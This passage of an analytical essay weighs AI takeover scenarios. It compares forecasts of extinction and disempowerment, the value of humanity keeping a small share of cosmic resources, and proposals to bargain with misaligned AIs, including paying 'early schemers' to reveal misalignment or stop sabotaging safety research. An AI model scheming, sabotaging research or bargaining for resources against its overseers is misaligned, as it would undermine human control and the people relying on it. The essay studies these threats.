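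Other forecasts combine extinction with disempowerment. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The same paper adapted the question for the audience at a Harvard event. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, probably in part because people already worried about AI chose to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question that the researchers had answered.

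Respondents must decide for themselves whether the solar-system case fits the wording. That outcome is as permanent as extinction. Someone who holds the total view would also consider it about as severe, but someone who cares mainly about how people live might not consider it severe at all. A researcher who put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent and of comfortable confinement to the solar system at 55 per cent could reasonably answer either 5 or 60 per cent.

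Grace and colleagues also asked how likely the long-run impact of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median was again 5 per cent, which they think might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment. But neither question described a comfortable life on a small share, so we can't tell from the answers how respondents would have classified it. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction caused by AI before 2100. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. These estimates may be lower partly because the question was narrower, but different people also answered it.

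*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports estimates from 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95. Comments from some respondents show that they interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but said it might not make the future bad. A third asked how much control most people have over their own time even now.

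Separate estimates for takeover and extinction would remove some of this confusion. One commenter on the survey put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35 per cent and mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after a takeover. With Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of extinction given takeover, that implies about a 9 per cent chance of extinction and a 26 per cent chance of takeover with survivors. The 26 per cent still includes both bare survival and flourishing around the Sun.

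### Is the size of the share worth influencing?

The verdict on small shares matters most to people who follow Maxipok, Bostrom's proposed rule of thumb for doing good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If keeping only the solar system is an existential catastrophe, strict followers would have no reason to prefer it to extinction, and if it isn't, they would have no reason to seek anything more.

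The rule makes sense if nearly all likely futures are either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad, and less useful when their value varies continuously.

MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of an action *x* into two parts:

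(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *b* marks a baseline in which the person wastes the time or money they could have used. The first part is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving futures without a catastrophe.

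In one example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future without that government is worth 100, eliminating the risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected value, and making the future less valuable subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5. Someone following Maxipok would create the government even though it lowers the expected value of the future by 4.

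Maxipok treats every existential catastrophe as equally bad, so it also gives no weight to improvements to small shares. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a takeover that leaves humans one star system, and an agreement could raise their share to 1 per cent of all resources. On the total view, the agreement would add about 0.3 per cent of the value of full human control, and so would reducing the chance of takeover from 30 to 29.7 per cent. But if losing 90 per cent of the best future's value counts as a catastrophe, keeping 1 per cent of resources still qualifies, so under Maxipok only reducing the chance of takeover has any value.

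MacAskill and Assadi would focus on "grand challenges" instead of existential risk. These are events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. In this example, raising the share to 1 per cent would qualify, but raising it from one star system to one galaxy would not, because on the total view it adds less than a hundred-billionth. But on the logarithmic scale, a galaxy is worth 32 percentage points more than a star system, so a 30 per cent chance of making that difference is worth nearly 10 per cent of the best future.

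MacAskill and Assadi's main objection to Dichotomy is that if different groups divided the universe, the future's value could fall anywhere between the extremes, even if the best uses of resources were thousands of times better than ordinary ones. Slightly increasing the share held by groups that use their territory well would make the future slightly better, but it wouldn't prevent anything drastic enough to call an existential catastrophe.

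Bostrom has suggested in reply that many sufficiently good civilisations would, over time, "asymptote to the optimal track". As MacAskill and Assadi understand him, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90 per cent. They compare this to a planet's gravity pulling in anything that comes close enough.

This kind of convergence wouldn't help humans who permanently held a small domain. They might learn to use it perfectly, but 1 per cent of the resources would still produce only 1 per cent of the possible value if value is proportional to resources. To prevent the loss, the AI would have to converge on the best use of its own share too. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that even a human dictator would reliably do so. A dictator could learn what was good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that might change their mind. An AI with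 fixed goals could do the same.

Nesov worries that people who aim only to prevent extinction will accept plans that leave humanity a small share of cosmic resources. He would prefer a lasting pause in developing AI that could advance technology without human help. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he argues that humanity might get far more of the universe by waiting perhaps 1,000 years. On Ord's figures, that delay would put only about one in five million of the galaxies we could now reach beyond our reach. Other disasters could happen in the meantime, but Nesov thinks humans would cause almost all of them, and that a civilisation able to maintain the pause could probably prevent those too.

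Most people alive today would not benefit from a thousand-year pause. Nesov recognises that their health and longer lives are the main remaining argument for speed, but suggests that people who care about this should take more interest in cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never exist could reasonably reject the pause, even if they agreed with all his forecasts.

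### A guaranteed share or a chance of everything

Suppose people can accept a guaranteed share *f* of all cosmic resources, or try to keep everything. If they try, they succeed with probability *p* and go extinct otherwise. Let extinction have a value of 0 and full human control a value of 1, and let *v*(*f*) be the value of the guaranteed share on that scale. The gamble's expected value is *p*, so people who judge options by expected value should take the share when

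*v*(*f*) > *p*.

The table gives the chance of success at which the two options are equally good. The logarithmic column takes present energy use as its baseline, and the last column uses the earlier curve with the lowest ceiling.

| Guaranteed share | Value proportional to resources | Logarithmic value | Value levels off near the scale of Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads on a little hardware | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ | 0.9% | 0.01% |
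| Earth with its sunlight | 4.5 × 10⁻³² | 11% | 76% |
| The Sun's whole output | 10⁻²² | 38% | almost 100% |
| One galaxy | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 70% | almost 100% |
| One per cent of everything | 1% | 94% | almost 100% |

If value is proportional to resources, people should accept a share only when *f*, the fraction they are offered, is greater than *p*, their chance of getting everything. They should therefore turn down the Sun for ever if the alternative is a one-in-a-trillion chance of everything. On the logarithmic scale, they should accept the Sun if their chance of getting everything is below about 38 per cent. If one star system provides nearly the maximum possible value, they should accept it unless they are almost certain to get everything.

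On the total view, if the AI gets everything when the gamble fails, the rule doesn't depend on exactly how well the AI would use the universe. Let *h* again be the value of each unit of resources in human hands and *a* its value in the AI's hands. Taking the guaranteed share is worth *a* + *f*(*h* − *a*), and gambling is worth *a* + *p*(*h* − *a*). If *h* is greater than *a*, the gamble is better whenever *p* is greater than *f*. If the AI would use resources better than humans, the preference reverses.

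The break-even points also assume that failure means extinction. Suppose instead that a victorious AI would have a 75 per cent chance of leaving people the solar system anyway. Refusing a guarantee of the solar system would then be much less dangerous, and on the logarithmic scale people should accept it only if their chance of winning is below about 13 per cent. If AIs would probably spare humanity, people therefore have more reason to hold out for a larger share.

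People with person-affecting views would mostly take the solar system rather than gamble for more, since it offers everyone now alive an extremely long and good life and the gamble might kill them all. Someone who values the trillionth year of life as much as the first should instead gamble at almost any odds, but that would also risk the lives of other people, who may want only a thousand good years.

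On the self-determination view, the choice depends on the terms of the guarantee. Someone who thinks self-rule and secure tenure are enough could accept a star system that humans can defend, unless the gamble was almost certain to succeed. They should be much less willing to accept a reserve that the AI manages. If self-rule and welfare each make up half the value of a good future, the reserve is worth at most 0.5, so they should gamble when the chance of success is above 50 per cent. If the value is instead self-rule multiplied by welfare, the reserve is worth nothing because it lacks self-rule, and any chance of success is better. If one company made the choice on everyone's behalf, humanity would not have governed itself, whichever option the company chose.

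### Could humans and AIs divide the universe?

People would face this choice only if someone could make a credible offer. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have humans bargain with misaligned AIs before any takeover, while humans still have something to trade. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the law professor Peter Salib, who argues that an AI with no cooperative options has only uncooperative ones.

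Even parties who value resources linearly can gain from a bargain if fighting might destroy what they both want. In one thought experiment, an AI has a 20 per cent chance of taking over and a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world in the attempt. It offers to give up the attempt in return for 25 per cent of the resources. If humans accept, the AI's expected share rises from 20 to 25 per cent, and humanity's rises from 70 to 75 per cent.

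Lukas Finnveden explains in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* (2025) that if fighting destroyed nothing, a united humanity and a united group of AIs would be in a zero-sum contest, provided both valued resources linearly. They would have more room for agreement if one side valued each additional unit of resources less than the last.

Suppose an AI has an even chance of taking everything, and humanity goes extinct if it succeeds. An AI that values resources linearly would demand at least half the universe to call off the attempt. Humans who valued resources linearly would also demand at least half, so the only possible deal would be an even split, and neither side would gain from it. Humans with logarithmic values would accept any share they valued at more than 50 per cent of the maximum. On the earlier scale, about 23,000 star systems would be enough, so a deal could leave them anything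 from that up to half of everything. Someone with the total view would see a deal near the bottom of that range as giving up an expected half of the universe for almost nothing.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a similar exchange between two people, Bill and Beth. Bill cares more linearly about resources in space than Beth does, so he effectively insures her, giving her a safer future in return for more resources on average. If humans took Beth's side of such a deal with an AI, they would give up most of the universe to avoid a small chance of losing it all.

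In a more lopsided thought experiment, an AI is 99.9 per cent sure it could take over, and it offers humans 0.05 per cent of the reachable universe if they don't resist. This share contains 5 × 10¹⁸ star systems and is worth about 91 per cent of the maximum on the logarithmic scale, so people with logarithmic values should accept. But if humans would keep everything whenever the AI failed, resisting gives them a 0.1 per cent chance of the whole reachable universe, which is worth twice as much as the offer on the total view. If half of the AI's failures would destroy the world, the two options are equally good on that view.

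The same logic applies to AIs' preferences. Finnveden notes that an AI with logarithmic preferences might be mostly satisfied with a millionth of the universe, which on the scale above is worth about 83 per cent as much as having everything. He expects that such an AI would probably get this much in most human-controlled futures if it had helped prevent a takeover. Only one person in a thousand would need to give it a thousandth of their resources out of gratitude. An explicit promise would therefore add less than it seems.

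Large promises are harder to believe. Finnveden imagines that humans sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources, with a 50 per cent chance that they would keep the promise. The AI might halve that chance to 25 per cent because it can't fully trust its evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5 per cent of all future resources to the AI, enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success. If humans did keep the promise, they would have given up half the universe to avoid a 10 per cent risk, which is a terrible exchange on the total view. On the logarithmic scale, half of everything is still worth 99 per cent of the maximum, so the same exchange is excellent. Finnveden says he is hesitant about it.

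Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs too weak to have a good chance of taking over. Such an AI could reveal its own misalignment or stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the AI company would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, with most of it held in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept the deal. More powerful AIs might demand a substantial fraction of control over the future. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* also suggests offering an AI resources to spend after superintelligence arrives, for example in exchange for pointing out where its copies had secretly sabotaged research.

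Finnveden roughly estimates that if an AI company promised 10 per cent of its equity to AIs, the risk of takeover might fall by about 0.1 percentage points. On the total view, if the AIs used that equity for nothing valuable, the promise would be worthwhile only if the equity ended up controlling less than about 0.1 per cent of cosmic resources. If value is logarithmic in resources, humans could give up a far larger share and the promise would still be worthwhile.

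There is little evidence on whether AIs would respond to such offers. Transformer describes an experiment by Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at the AI company Anthropic. They let the company's model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some cases offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, but offering money changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objections directly to Fish. An AI's response to a few thousand dollars may also reveal very little about how it would respond to an offer of galaxies. It is also unclear whether an agreement with one copy of a model would bind the others.

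### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Someone unsure about the value of a small share could average the columns of the table. If they give equal weight to proportional value, logarithmic value and the low ceiling, a guarantee of the Sun is worth (0 + 0.38 + 1)/3, or about 46 per cent of the value of having everything. They should accept it unless their chance of winning the gamble is above 46 per cent.

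This average, like the earlier one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's three views, assumes that the same gap matters equally on each view. MacAskill and Assadi list other ways to put different theories on one scale. One is to pick two outcomes and assume that the gap between them is equally large on every theory. If extinction is worth 0 and a flourishing solar system is worth 1 on every view, then having everything is worth 1 on the low-ceiling view, about 2.7 on the logarithmic view and 10²² on the proportional view. The average is about 3 × 10²¹, so people should accept the Sun only if their chance of winning, *p*, is below 3 × 10⁻²². Changing the scale reverses the decision for almost any realistic *p*, even though the person's beliefs stay the same.

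Another method treats the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes as equally large under every theory. This also favours the proportional view if the low-ceiling view sets no floor on how bad the world can be. Nearly all of the low-ceiling view's gap then lies below extinction, so that view has little influence on a choice between extinction, the Sun and a good universe.

MacAskill and Assadi report no consensus on how to compare units of value across theories, or on whether such comparisons mean anything. A theory can rank gambles without specifying how its units convert into another theory's. Setting a common scale by giving two ordinary outcomes the same values under every theory also gives great weight to the theory with the highest stakes. They illustrate this with theories that differ on how much better the best uses of resources are than most others. A theory on which they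 are 1,000 times better can outweigh a more likely one on which they are ten times better. A theory on which they are 100,000 times better can then outweigh both, and one on which they are ten billion times better can outweigh that. Unless confidence falls fast enough as these multiples grow, the expected value is not finite.

People can sometimes avoid the comparison by finding an option that is at least as good as the others on every view. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of keeping everything, and could arrange for the AI to leave them the solar system if they fail. On the total view, this is worth very slightly more than the 20 per cent that the gamble is worth without a fallback. On the logarithmic scale, it is worth about 50 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), compared with 38 per cent for accepting the solar system without gambling. On the low-ceiling view, it is worth almost 100 per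 cent. Humans and AIs might both want an agreement that the winner will leave the loser a small domain.

The difficulty is that nobody could enforce the AI's promise after it had won. The arrangement could also make people less careful about preventing a takeover. If this lowered their chance of keeping everything from 20 to 19 per cent, the arrangement would still be an excellent trade on the logarithmic and low-ceiling views, but on the total view they would have given up the equivalent of 10²⁰ star systems to guarantee one.
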